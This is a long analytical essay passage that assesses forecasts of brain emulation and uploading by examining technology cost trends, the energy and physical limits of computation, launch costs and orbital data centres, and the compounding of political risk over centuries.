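A sceptic can ask why a trend should continue just because it has lasted until now. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, answered with a hindcast, a test in which a method forecasts a past period using only earlier data. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and polystyrene, and tested the method on the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount.

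1. Pick a year in one technology's record and ignore everything after it.
2. Take the latest six years of costs, which contain five yearly changes, and average those changes to get the trend.
3. Extend the trend from the latest cost, up to 20 years ahead.
4. Compare each forecast with the real cost, then move to another year and repeat.

This gave them 6,391 forecasts. To predict how large the errors should be, they modelled cost as a random walk with drift. If yₜ is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, then

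yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that gets cheaper, and nₜ is a random shock. μ was −0.50 for transistors, a fall of about 39% a year, and −0.10 for solar panels.

If the cost of chips follows a random walk with drift, a shortage that makes them 20% more expensive than expected this year also raises the best forecast for every later year by 20%. People often draw a trend as a straight line on a logarithmic chart and expect the cost to return to the line after a bad year, but a random walk has no tendency to do so. Shocks accumulate, so forecast errors tend to grow with the number of years ahead, even when the forecaster knows the drift exactly.

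Nobody does know it exactly, and this adds a second source of error. When the shocks are independent of each other, the variance of the forecast error (measured on the logarithm of cost) is

K² × (τ + τ²/m).

K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The term τ comes from the accumulating shocks. The term τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated drift, which recurs in every year of the forecast, and it is the larger term when τ exceeds m. A forecaster who also estimates K from the same data should multiply the average squared error, in units of the estimated K², by (m − 1)/(m − 3). This doubles it when m is 5 and adds about 5% when m is 40.

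The assumption that each year's shock is independent was wrong. Squared errors in the real data were about twice as large as this version of the model predicted. Farmer and Lafond got a good match by letting 63% of each year's shock carry over into the next year, so that good and bad years tend to come in runs. They chose 63% because it fitted the errors, but a direct estimate from the individual technologies gave only 25%, so the exact figure is doubtful. But the errors grew as forecasts looked further ahead, in the way the formula predicts, and shrank as the forecasts used more years of past data.

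Here is what both versions imply for a technology with K = 0.2 and 40 years of data. Each entry is one standard deviation, expressed as a factor. A factor of 3 means the real cost has roughly a two-in-three chance of falling between one third and three times the forecast.

| Years ahead | Independent shocks | 63% carried over |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 4 |
| 50 | 8 | 18 |
| 100 | 42 | 170 |
| 300 | 24,000 | 1,000,000 |

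Setting K to 0.2 slightly favors computing, because the historical values were 0.24 for transistors and 0.38 for memory chips. With K at 0.38, even the independent version gives a factor of 8 after 20 years.

### Why this doesn't stretch to centuries

Farmer and Lafond limited their main test to forecasts up to 20 years ahead because the data thin out quickly beyond that. They found that including every possible forecast, up to 73 years ahead, made little difference. But the record for American milk covers 79 years and no other covers more than 40, so every forecast more than 34 years ahead was about milk. The longest possible forecast for transistors was 32 years.

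Even within the 20 years, progress tended to be a little slower than forecast at horizons beyond about 11 years. Farmer and Lafond also selected the technologies with hindsight, because they needed the whole record to see which ones had improved. A forecaster in 1970 couldn't have known that transistors would be selected and nuclear power would not. (For several decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three.) The test therefore shows how well trends continue among technologies that did keep improving, which is an easier question than whether a given technology will keep improving.

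At the transistor's historical rate of improvement, a 24,000-fold error in cost amounts to only about 20 years of progress, so it isn't the main reason to give up on forecasts for three centuries ahead. If the formula is reliable, a forecaster today could date a hardware milestone in the 2320s to within about 20 years, or 28 with the larger errors.

The formula assumes that the drift never changes, which gives absurd results over long periods. If prices fell 39% a year for three hundred years, a transistor would become 10⁶⁵ times cheaper, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Farmer and Lafond note that studies of computing have found accelerating improvement over long periods, so a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only for spans of 50 years or less. Their error bars are a good starting point for a forecast about computers in the 2040s. Somebody forecasting for 2300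 can't rely on the past rate and needs an argument about what will drive progress and what could stop it.

### Progress by the calendar or by the factory

Under Moore's law, the cost of chips falls with time, regardless of how many are made. Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, ties cost to production experience instead. Each time the total number of units ever made doubles, the cost of making one falls by the same percentage. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimate in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that solar panels get 23% cheaper with each doubling.

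They ran a similar hindcast on 51 of the 53 technologies to compare the two laws. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though it had the large advantage of using the true figures for future production, which no real forecaster would have.

Production tends to grow exponentially. Total output of solar panels grew by about 37% a year, so it doubled every 2.2 years. A 23% fall in cost with each doubling is therefore the same as a fall of about 11% a year, which a forecaster could work out from the yearly trend without any production figures. As long as production keeps growing at its old rate, the data can't show whether cost depends on time or on total output.

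Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. If the total number of solar panels ever made grew by only 5% a year, Wright's law would predict a price fall of under 2% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 11%. So if Wright's law is right, extending Moore's law for centuries assumes that the market will also grow exponentially for centuries.

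Lafond and colleagues do not claim that production causes the fall in cost. Falling costs may partly drive production instead, since people buy more of something when it gets cheaper, and research can cut costs without any extra production. But if production experience does reduce costs, hardware has an advantage over the other things an upload requires, because millions of customers pay for better chips for unrelated uses. The market for brain scanners is tiny, so their makers would have few chances to learn from mass production unless a government or a very rich enthusiast bought many of them.

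### Exponential or S-shaped?

Nothing physical grows exponentially for ever, so over a long enough period it is more realistic to expect an S-shaped curve, which rises like an exponential at first and then levels off. The two curves are almost identical until the levelling-off begins. Suppose computation per dollar is 1 today and doubles every two years. Using invented numbers, we can compare a future without a ceiling to two S-shaped ones.

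| Years from now | No ceiling | Ceiling at 1,000,000 | Ceiling at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 510 |
| 40 | 1,000,000 | 510,000 | 1,000 |
| 60 | 1,100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Today, the lowest curve's growth rate differs from the exponential's by a tenth of one percent, which is far too small to detect in data that fluctuate by 20% from year to year. The gap between the two curves is a factor of two after 20 years, still well within the error bars, but grows to a factor of a million by year 60.

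Real data are just as hard to interpret. In mid-2024, Epoch AI's price figures gave good reason to think that computation per dollar had stopped improving, but it doubled shortly afterward. The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI finds some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

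Sandberg's simulation shows how little past data can reveal about where growth in computing power will level off. Across his S-shaped curves, the computing power a dollar would buy in 2100 had a median of 7.7 × 10²⁰ million instructions per second. The 90% interval ran from 1.3 × 10⁹ to 3.0 × 10⁴⁶, or about 37 orders of magnitude. At the top end, one dollar would buy roughly as much computing as hundreds of kilograms of matter could do at the limits of physics. The other dataset he tried, from Nordhaus, gave a lower range that was still 14 orders of magnitude wide.

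When Sandberg replaced the S-shaped curves with a pure exponential, the median date for a brain emulation moved from 2064 to 2115, even though an exponential has no ceiling. The date moved later because an exponential fitted to the whole record follows its average pace, and computing improved faster than average after 2000. The S-shaped curves project that faster pace forward before they level off. The middle half of the dates spans about as many years with either type of curve, but with the exponential it runs from 2101 to 2129 and doesn't overlap the range from the S-shaped curves. Neither range includes the uncertainty about which type of curve is right.

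An S-curve is the more sensible assumption for a forecast that covers centuries, but forecasters have to estimate its ceiling from physics and engineering, not from the fit. They also have to consider whether a new technology will start another curve when the old one flattens. For example, when chip switching speeds stopped rising much, manufacturers put more processors on each chip, and performance kept rising, at least for work that programmers could divide between them.

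### A sceptic's hardware forecast, twelve years on

The sceptic in the 2014 cryonics thread expected the world's total computing power to grow between 10,000-fold and 10,000,000-fold in 20 to 30 years, then stagnate or grow slowly. He thought exponential growth would hit physical limits in 30 to 40 years at most, and accepted 20 years as realistic.

Another participant was more pessimistic. Chipmakers were then using a 22 nm process, and he expected photolithography, the technique of printing circuits with light, to reach its limit at around 5 to 10 nm, with no other method of mass production in sight. The forecast was wrong if it referred to the names of processes, since SemiWiki reported that TSMC had scheduled mass production of its 2 nm process for the second half of 2025. But those names stopped describing any real dimension long ago. The transistor gates in TSMC's "3 nm" process are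 about 12 nm long, according to an essay on chip design by Manish KL (2026), so the forecast may still prove right if it referred to gate length.

In either case it was a poor guide to when progress would end, because manufacturers didn't need to shrink every part in proportion. TSMC's 2 nm process changes the transistor's shape so that the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current. The gains are modest by historical standards. SemiWiki reports 14–15% more speed for the same power, or up to 35% less power.

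The sceptic's forecast has held up better. His range implies growth of 36% to 124% a year. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips has grown by about 130% a year since 2019. It puts growth for all the major designers' AI chips at about 230% a year since 2022, and the world's stock tripled in 2025. These rates are above his range, but they leave out phones, laptops and ordinary servers, which made up nearly all of the world's computing power in 2014 and have not had a comparable boom. On this partial evidence, his range looks reasonable or a little low so far. He predicted stagnation, but not before 2034.

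Spending is a better reason to expect a slowdown than lithography. If the total capacity of new AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 49% more capacity each year, spending on them must be growing by about 68% a year. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, buyers already spend tens of billions of dollars a quarter. Ten more years of growth at that rate would multiply spending by about 180, to trillions of dollars a quarter. Unless AI makes the world economy far larger, spending growth has to slow before then, and total computing power would afterwards grow only about as fast as computation per dollar. The sceptic allowed for this when he said that the total would also depend on how much people chose to invest.

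A slowdown of this kind would hardly affect a first emulation. Epoch AI puts the world's AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 processors. If the 20,000 processors in Schons's estimate were H100s, the world's supply would be enough for about 750 human-sized models made of the simplest digital neurons. A billion such models would need over a million times as much computing power. If spending stayed level and computation per dollar kept growing by 49% a year, building that much would take about 35 years. If computation per dollar stalled as well, spending on chips would have to rise about a millionfold, and more detailed neurons would cost still more.

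## Energy and access to space

The chips that run an emulation need power for as long as the emulated person lives. An ordinary data centre could supply enough for one emulation. A billion might need a large share of the world's electricity, and the trillions that Hanson predicts might need resources from beyond Earth. So a forecaster who doesn't say how many emulations the forecast covers can't say whether it requires assumptions about energy and cheap rockets.

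### From one emulation to a trillion

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Sandberg estimated how much power an emulation would need by combining his simulation runs with random projections of Koomey's law, the trend in computation per joule. In most runs the first emulation drew far more power than a brain, and in some it drew more than the world's electricity production. He thought energy was most likely to be a constraint in runs where emulation came early and hardware was the last requirement to be met. When neuroscience came last, chips had already improved for decades, and an emulation could need very little power.

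The extreme results deserve some doubt. Sandberg drew the efficiency of computers and their price independently, although he expected great success in one to accompany great success in the other. The model also ignores the cost of energy, so a run in which one emulation needed more electricity than the world produces still counted as a success. Including this cost would delay emulation in some runs or rule it out.

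The figure for today's hardware is less alarming. Schons's model of a human-sized brain, built from the simplest digital neurons, would need about 20,000 graphics processors. If these were Nvidia H100s, which draw up to 700 watts each, they would draw up to 14 megawatts before cooling. That is as much as 700,000 human brains use, and the model would still run slowly. But many data centres already draw more, so power wouldn't stop a rich sponsor from running one.

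Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026) gives world electricity demand in 2025 as 31,779 terawatt-hours (TWh), an average of 3.6 terawatts (TW). Total annual energy use was 655 exajoules, according to Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026), which works out to an average of 21 TW.

| Power per emulation | A billion emulations | A trillion emulations |
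|---|---|---|
| 20 watts, like a brain | 0.02 TW, or 0.6% of world electricity | 20 TW, about all the energy the world uses |
| 1 kilowatt | 1 TW, or 28% of world electricity | 1,000 TW, or 48 times world energy use |
| 14 megawatts | 14,000 TW, or 670 times world energy use | 14,000,000 TW, or 80 times the sunlight reaching Earth |

The bottom row shows why the 2014 sceptic made a good point about the efficiency of brains. The point is close to decisive against running billions of emulations on present chips, but it is barely an objection to running a single one.

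A billion emulations at one kilowatt each would be much easier to supply. They would use 8,760 TWh a year. Electricity demand grew by 849 TWh in 2025, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), so adding enough supply at that pace would take about ten years if no other demand grew. Cutting each emulation's power use from 14 megawatts to one kilowatt, a 14,000-fold improvement, would be harder. If the energy efficiency of AI chips kept rising by 40% a year, that would take 28 years, or longer if an emulation needs more detailed neurons.

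Even a trillion emulations, each using one kilowatt, wouldn't strictly need access to space. Solar panels that averaged 40 watts per square metre over day and night could power them from 25 million square kilometres, roughly the area of North America. This is physically possible, though governments might refuse to give up that much land.

### The least energy a calculation can use

An efficiency trend can't continue for ever. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

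E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it has one known value. The surroundings have to take up the disorder that the memory has lost, and they take it up as heat. At room temperature, about 300 K, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

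An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and uses 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each, which is 240 million times the Landauer limit for erasing a single bit. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, that gap would close in 57 years. But each operation erases many bits, and if it erases a thousand, chips would reach the limit in 37 years. This is broadly consistent with Sandberg's random futures, which increasingly approached or passed the limit after 2050.

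The limit matters more if an emulation needs more computation. Sandberg thought emulation was unlikely to be feasible if it needed more than 10³³ instructions a second, roughly what he expected a model that tracks the brain's proteins to need. If each instruction erased just one bit, with the minimum energy the limit allows, one emulation running at that rate would draw 2.9 terawatts, or about 80% of the world's electricity. A model that needed a billion times less computation would draw 2.9 kilowatts.

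Cooling the computers is not an easy way around this. Sandberg notes that going from 300 K to 3 K lowers the limit only a hundredfold and requires energy for cooling. On Earth there is no net gain, because even an ideal refrigerator would use as much energy pumping the heat back up to room temperature as the lower temperature had saved.

Reversible computing could use less energy than Landauer's limit, because the limit applies only to erasing information. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise outputs 0. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, so the gate has erased information. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. A reversible computer can do a calculation, copy the answer, and then run the calculation backwards to clear its memory without erasing the intermediate results.

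Reversible computing saves energy but needs extra memory and extra steps. The circuits also have to switch slowly to waste little heat, so maintaining speed takes more hardware. A brain emulation is hard to run reversibly because neurons lose information about their earlier states, and so would an accurate model of them. The computer would have to store that history for as long as the emulated person lived, or erase it and use at least the energy that Landauer's principle requires. The minimum energy would then depend on how much information the emulated brain loses, which could be far less than the number of bits an ordinary computer erases while modelling it.

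Without reversible computing, Koomey's law probably has to end this century. This is a serious obstacle to emulations that track individual molecules, but it may never matter for those that use simple digital neurons. They need a 14,000-fold improvement in energy efficiency to run on a kilowatt, which is less than the improvement still physically possible, even if each operation erases a thousand bits.

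### Waiting for a grid connection

Electricity is already limiting the growth of computing, long before any physical limit applies. The International Energy Agency estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030. That is an average of 55 gigawatts in 2025 and 108 in 2030, so all the world's data centres in 2030 would draw about a tenth of the power that a billion one-kilowatt emulations need.

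The IEA thinks demand would grow faster if gas turbines, grid connections and memory chips were not so scarce. Some American developers plan to burn gas on site instead of waiting for the grid, but to make that supply reliable they have to build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than they would otherwise need. Turbine orders had already jumped by 70% in 2025. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports the agency's newer projection of 1,000 TWh and adds that planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the grids there can support at peak demand.

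These are shortages of equipment and connections rather than of energy, since data centres used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025. They are good evidence against a billion emulations in the 2030s and almost no evidence about the 2200s. Even the IEA sees a possibility of faster growth after 2030, once manufacturers have expanded. (Local opposition to power stations and data centres is harder to outbuild.)

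More efficient computers won't necessarily reduce total energy use either. According to the IEA, the energy used per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, yet consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. More people used AI, and they used it for video and long chains of reasoning, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query. The same could happen with emulations, because someone who could run one at half the cost might run two, or run the same one twice as fast.

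In the 2014 thread, another participant suggested that fusion might make energy "too cheap to meter". The sceptic answered that the only practical fusion reaction would bombard the reactor with neutrons, making it radioactive, and that it needs a fuel bred from lithium. He thought lithium reserves might last thousands of years, but fuel is a small part of the cost of nuclear power. Most of the cost is in building, maintaining and dismantling the plant, and a fusion plant would probably be more complicated than a fission one. This is a strong argument that abundant fuel doesn't guarantee cheap electricity.

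He also doubted that any breakthrough would hugely increase the supply of energy. Solar power has since grown from 256 TWh in 2015 to 2,778 TWh in 2025, according to Ember, and the price of batteries fell by 20% in 2024 and 45% in 2025. This growth needed only a known technology that kept getting cheaper, not a scientific breakthrough. Solar output has been doubling about every three years. Three and a half more doublings would match the world's total electricity demand in 2025, though growth will presumably slow before then.

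### Tenfold every century

The sceptic recommended the work of Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, who has argued since 2011 that growth in energy use must end within a few centuries. Murphy's argument is mostly arithmetic. Energy use that rises by 2.3% a year grows about tenfold each century. He chose that rate for convenience, and the long-run American average was closer to 3%.

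Here is the same calculation from today's 21 TW. Earth absorbs about 122,000 TW of sunlight.

| Years from now | Energy use | Compared with absorbed sunlight | Warming from waste heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 210 TW | 0.2% | 0.1 °C |
| 200 | 2,100 TW | 2% | 1.2 °C |
| 300 | 21,000 TW | 17% | 12 °C |
| 400 | 210,000 TW | 170% | 82 °C |

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the planet can shed more heat only by getting warmer. The last column is for energy from fission or fusion and excludes changes in clouds, ice and greenhouse gases. Solar panels add much less heat, because most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the ground anyway. But at this rate, demand would exceed the sunlight available on Earth before year 400.

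Growth at 2.3% a year can't last four centuries on Earth, whatever the technology. Actual growth is slower. Ember's *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) gives 1.7% for 2025, and the IEA gives 1.3%. At 1.3% a year, energy use would reach 1,000 TW in 300 years, enough to run a trillion emulations at one kilowatt each if they used all of it.

Economists usually reply that output doesn't have to grow in step with energy use. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what people pay for, and a better medicine or program can be worth more than the old one without taking more energy to make. In 2024, world GDP grew by 3.2% and energy demand by 2.2%, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Global Energy Review*. The IEA expects an AI boom to raise energy demand by less than it raises output, because most of the gains would go to office work in rich countries.

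Murphy accepts that efficiency improves but points out that most physical tasks need a minimum amount of energy. If energy use stopped growing and the economy didn't, nearly all the growth would eventually have to come from activities that use almost no energy. Energy would become a negligible share of spending, though everyone would still depend on it. He finds this implausible, since somebody could then buy up the world's energy for very little. Economists can point to food as a counterexample. Producing it once took most people's labour, and farm output now accounts for a few percent of spending in rich countries, though nobody can do without food. The record so far can't settle the matter, because output outpacing energy use by one percentage point in one year doesn't show that it can do so for three hundred years.

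Uploading would be one way to get more from the same energy. The world uses 21 TW, or about 2.5 kilowatts per person, including heating, transport and industry. An emulation that ran on one kilowatt would use less than half that, not counting the energy needed to make the computers. Murphy's argument is therefore a poor reason to doubt that uploading will happen, but a better reason to doubt forecasts that the number of emulations will keep growing or that the chip market will grow exponentially for centuries.

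### What launch forecasters promised

Murphy also doubted that leaving Earth would offer an escape from a limit on its energy. He considered only rockets, though, and not untested ideas such as the mass driver, an electromagnetic catapult that could throw material off the Moon. The history of launch forecasts gives some support to his pessimism.

In the early 1970s NASA expected its Space Shuttle to fly as often as 60 times a year for about $10 million a flight, or some $55 million in 2010 dollars. The Shuttle flew 135 times in thirty years and never more than nine times in one year. The whole programme cost about $1.5 billion per flight, 27 times the forecast. That includes development, but NASA's own figure of about $450 million for a single mission was still eight times the forecast. The cost forecast failed because the flight rate forecast did. The savings depended on dividing a large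 fixed workforce among many flights, but each orbiter needed months of work before it could fly again.

Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton, made a more ambitious forecast that relied partly on the Shuttle making launches cheap. In 1974 he proposed settlements inside huge rotating cylinders. The first would house 10,000 people as early as 1988, and by 2008 there would be room for millions. In 2008 the International Space Station had a permanent crew of three. The Shuttle never provided the cheap launches O'Neill's plan needed, so the plan had little chance even if his engineering was sound.

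The frequent, much cheaper flights forecast for the Shuttle did eventually arrive, some forty years late and on a different rocket. SpaceX's Falcon 9, which reuses its first stage, flew more than 130 times in 2024, over twice the rate NASA had once promised for the Shuttle. At advertised prices, a full load cost roughly $3,000 to $4,000 a kilogram, compared with about $50,000 on the Shuttle.

### Where Starship stands

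SpaceX hopes to cut the price again with Starship, whose booster and upper stage are both meant to be reusable. In September 2019 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said he wanted to reach orbit in less than six months. Starship first reached orbit seven years later, on 28 September 2026, and released 26 Starlink internet satellites (WFIT, *SpaceX's Starship launches on first orbital mission from Texas*, 2026). One of the upper stage's six engines failed on the way up, and managers shortened the mission from ten hours to three.

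The next flight was on 13 November. Its upper stage spent 22 hours in orbit before the launch tower's mechanical arms caught it, the first time SpaceX had recovered one from space. The booster exploded over the Gulf of Mexico. ABC News' *SpaceX’s Starship returns from orbit, caught by launch pad arms* (2026) counts this as the 15th flight since 2023, or about four a year, close to the Shuttle's average. Engadget's *SpaceX successfully catches Starship after launch for the first time* (2026) notes that SpaceX has caught and reflown boosters of an earlier design. No upper stage has flown twice, so nobody knows what it costs to prepare one for another flight. In early December, TuttoTech's *Starship Flight 16 potrebbe arrivare il 16 dicembre* (2026) reported that the next test would come no earlier than 16 December and might slip into 2027.

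### Computers in orbit

In January 2026, SpaceX applied to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. The FCC (2026) notice of the application quotes SpaceX describing the plan as a "first step" towards a civilisation that can use the Sun's full power. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) bases the case on abundant solar energy and on radiating waste heat into space. Musk has added that there are no neighbouring landowners in orbit to object.

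The FCC approved Starmind, SpaceX's plan for orbital data centres, on 25 November. SpaceX wants to launch the first satellite in the third quarter of 2027, according to Mediasat's *SpaceX Gets Approval to Launch 1 Million Data Center Satellites* (2026). The authorisation gives it until 2033 to deploy the first satellites, according to Aviation Week's *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Mediasat also reports that Google and a company called Starcloud have already flown experimental AI satellites.

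*FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) describes satellites 70 to 75 metres long. If we assume that each could supply its computers with 250 kilowatts, a million of them would supply 250 gigawatts. That is over four times the combined average power use of all data centres on Earth in 2025, and enough for 250 million one-kilowatt emulations. The satellites would have to radiate their heat away, because a vacuum can't carry it off. Even a perfect radiator at room temperature, using both faces, would need to be about 270 square metres to shed 250 kilowatts.

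Launching that many is a bigger problem. Starship can carry at most 60 of the new Starlink satellites, which last about five years. If Starmind's satellites were no heavier and lasted as long, keeping a million in orbit would take about 3,300 launches a year, or nine a day. Given their size, they are likely to be heavier. Tesla Mag's *Starship vol 16* (2026) reports that US regulators have completed an environmental review for up to 44 Starship launches a year from Florida and are reviewing up to 100 a year from Texas. If SpaceX used all 144 launches to carry 60 satellites each, it could keep only about 43,000 satellites in orbit, fewer than half of the 100,000 it wants for Starlink alone. The company has announced a $100 billion launch site in Louisiana, with dozens of pads and first flights in 2029.

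The approval is better evidence of what SpaceX wants than of what it will build. The plan matters for uploading mainly as another source of electricity. A billion emulations would need it only if grids on Earth don't expand fast enough. Supplying one terawatt from orbit would then take four million satellites of 250 kilowatts each, four times as many as the FCC has approved.

### Will reaching orbit be cheap by 2126?

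Here, "cheap" launch means less than $100 a kilogram, about a thirtieth of the Falcon 9 price. The best argument that prices will fall this far within a century starts with the energy required. Putting a kilogram into low orbit gives it about 9 kilowatt-hours of energy, about a dollar's worth of electricity. Rockets waste most of the energy in their fuel, but most of today's price pays for hardware and labour, which reuse and practice can reduce. Prices have already fallen more than tenfold since the Shuttle, and SpaceX has recovered both halves of Starship, though not on the same flight. If Starship fails, a century leaves time for several competitors to try again.

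That argument would be much stronger if somebody had flown the same upper stage many times with little work between flights. The Shuttle's orbiters were also reusable, but repairs used up the savings. Lower costs also don't always lead to lower prices. SpaceX reused Falcon 9 boosters more often in the early 2020s but still raised the rocket's advertised price, because no rival was undercutting it.

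The first objection is that demand may be too low. A rocket that could fly thousands of times a year is cheap only if people want thousands of flights, and the 2014 sceptic saw nothing in space worth the cost of fetching it. Much of today's demand comes from SpaceX launching its own Starlink satellites, and Starmind would add to that only if computing were cheaper in orbit than on the ground. SpaceX warned in a filing before its stock-market listing in June that any delay in reusing Starship or increasing its flight rate would limit the company's growth. If orbital computing fails commercially, Starship could end up like the Shuttle, with too few flights to pay for a large fixed workforce. More satellites also raise the risk of collisions, which could make some orbits expensive to use however cheap launches become.

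None of this shows that launch will stay expensive for a hundred years. Pessimists have a good record on dates, but one who had projected the Shuttle's prices forward to 2024 would have overestimated launch prices by more than a factor of ten. A single large customer, such as a government that wanted a Moon base, could supply the demand that private buyers didn't. If launch does stay expensive, that would most weaken forecasts of trillions of emulations that each need far more power than a brain.

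## Political continuity over decades and centuries

Cheap launch, like most of what uploading needs, depends on somebody paying for the work and governments allowing it for as long as it takes. A forecast that reaches 2300 assumes that no war, collapse, ban or loss of interest will end the research first. The risk looks small in any one year but can become very large over three centuries, though much depends on whether an interruption ends the work or only delays it.

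### A small risk, repeated

The hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Here the event is something that stops the research. If the hazard rate is f every year, the research gets through one year with probability 1 − f and through T years with probability (1 − f)^T. The probability of a stop within T years is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^T.

A 1% yearly risk compounds to 63% over one century and 95% over three. But nobody knows that the rate is 1%, and uncertainty about it changes these figures a great deal. Suppose a forecaster thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, which average 1%.

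| Yearly risk | Stop within 25 years | Within 100 years | Within 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% | 95% |
| 1.9% | 38% | 85% | 99.7% |
| Even odds of 0.1% or 1.9% | 20% | 47% | 63% |

The unsure forecaster gives the research a 37% chance of lasting 300 years, while a forecaster certain that the annual risk is 1% gives it 5%. Nearly all of that 37% comes from the possibility that the lower rate is the true one. Each quiet year is evidence for the lower rate. After a quiet century, the unsure forecaster's probability for the lower rate rises from 50% to 86%, and the estimated risk for the following year falls from 1% to 0.35%, even though the real rate hasn't changed.

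This helps only if a low rate is a serious possibility. Someone who thinks the yearly rate is either 0.8% or 1.2% still gets a 94% risk over three centuries. So optimists and pessimists about the far future disagree largely about whether the yearly risk could be as low as 0.1%, and a few decades of history can't settle that.

### Stops and delays

The formula should count only the years until researchers succeed, but people often count all the years until the deadline. A war in 2250 can't prevent an upload that happened in 2130. Suppose the yearly risk that research stops permanently is 0.5%. The chance that it stops before uploading arrives is 39% if uploading needs a hundred years of work, and 22% if it needs fifty. Faster research therefore lowers the total political risk, unless the speed itself creates opposition.

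Most political disasters also don't stop anything permanently. If a project needs a hundred years of work, and each working year carries a 1% chance of a disaster that ends the project, it has a 37% chance of success, whether the deadline is in a hundred years or a thousand. Suppose instead that each disaster stops work for ten years, after which it resumes where it left off. The chance of success is still 37% if the deadline is in exactly a hundred years, because any delay would make the project miss the deadline, but it rises to over 99.9% if the deadline is in 150 years.

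A claim about "a few centuries" can still come true after several wars, depressions and hostile governments. It requires only that people don't go extinct, that no ban is both permanent and worldwide, and that somebody eventually resumes the work. So ordinary political trouble does little to support the 2014 sceptic's denial. A twenty-year war would make uploading less likely to exist by 2060, but would have very little effect on whether it exists by 2300.

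Somebody could still be uploaded by 2300 even if a decade of progress were lost. A forecast that a particular frozen person will be uploaded is more vulnerable to interruptions, because someone has to keep the brain cold, and even a month without cooling might destroy it.

### What specialists foresaw in 1988 and 1997

Few people have tested political forecasts over more than a few years. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts up to 34 years after they were made. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his long-running studies of expert political judgement, had collected them in 1988 and 1997 as a sideline to a larger project, and the last could not be scored until 2022.

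In both years he asked how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verified test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he added 40 questions about whether a country would lose territory to a secession or change its borders with a neighbour. Thirteen people took part in 1988, including four specialists in nuclear weapons. Thirty-four took part in 1997, including 11 nuclear specialists and 9 specialists in borders and secession.

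Over 25 years, the answer was yes for 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

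| | Years ahead | Always predicting no change | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| | 25 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders and secession | 5 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| | 10 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | 25 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Everyone's errors grew with the horizon. Over five years, the nuclear specialists did no better than a forecast of no change, but over 25 years their error was less than half that forecast's. They gave an average of 72% to the declarations that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% from the generalists. The border specialists had no such advantage over generalists. At 25 years, they gave an average of 37% to changes that happened and 14% to those that didn't, compared with 41% and 14% from the generalists.

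In a follow-up paper, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) accept another researcher's explanation for the difference. Building a nuclear bomb has a few well-understood requirements, so a specialist can ask whether a country has the technology and the money, and whether its leaders think a bomb is worth the sanctions. Borders change for many local reasons, and hardly anyone is an expert on separatists in Sri Lanka, Spain and Nigeria at once.

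By this standard, a ban on brain emulation is probably more like a border change than like nuclear proliferation. It might come from religious objections, fear for jobs, a scandal over a botched scan, or a government's worry about a rival's copied scientists. A specialist in the politics of science may therefore not be much better than a non-specialist at predicting one, even 25 years ahead.

### Did they compound the risk?

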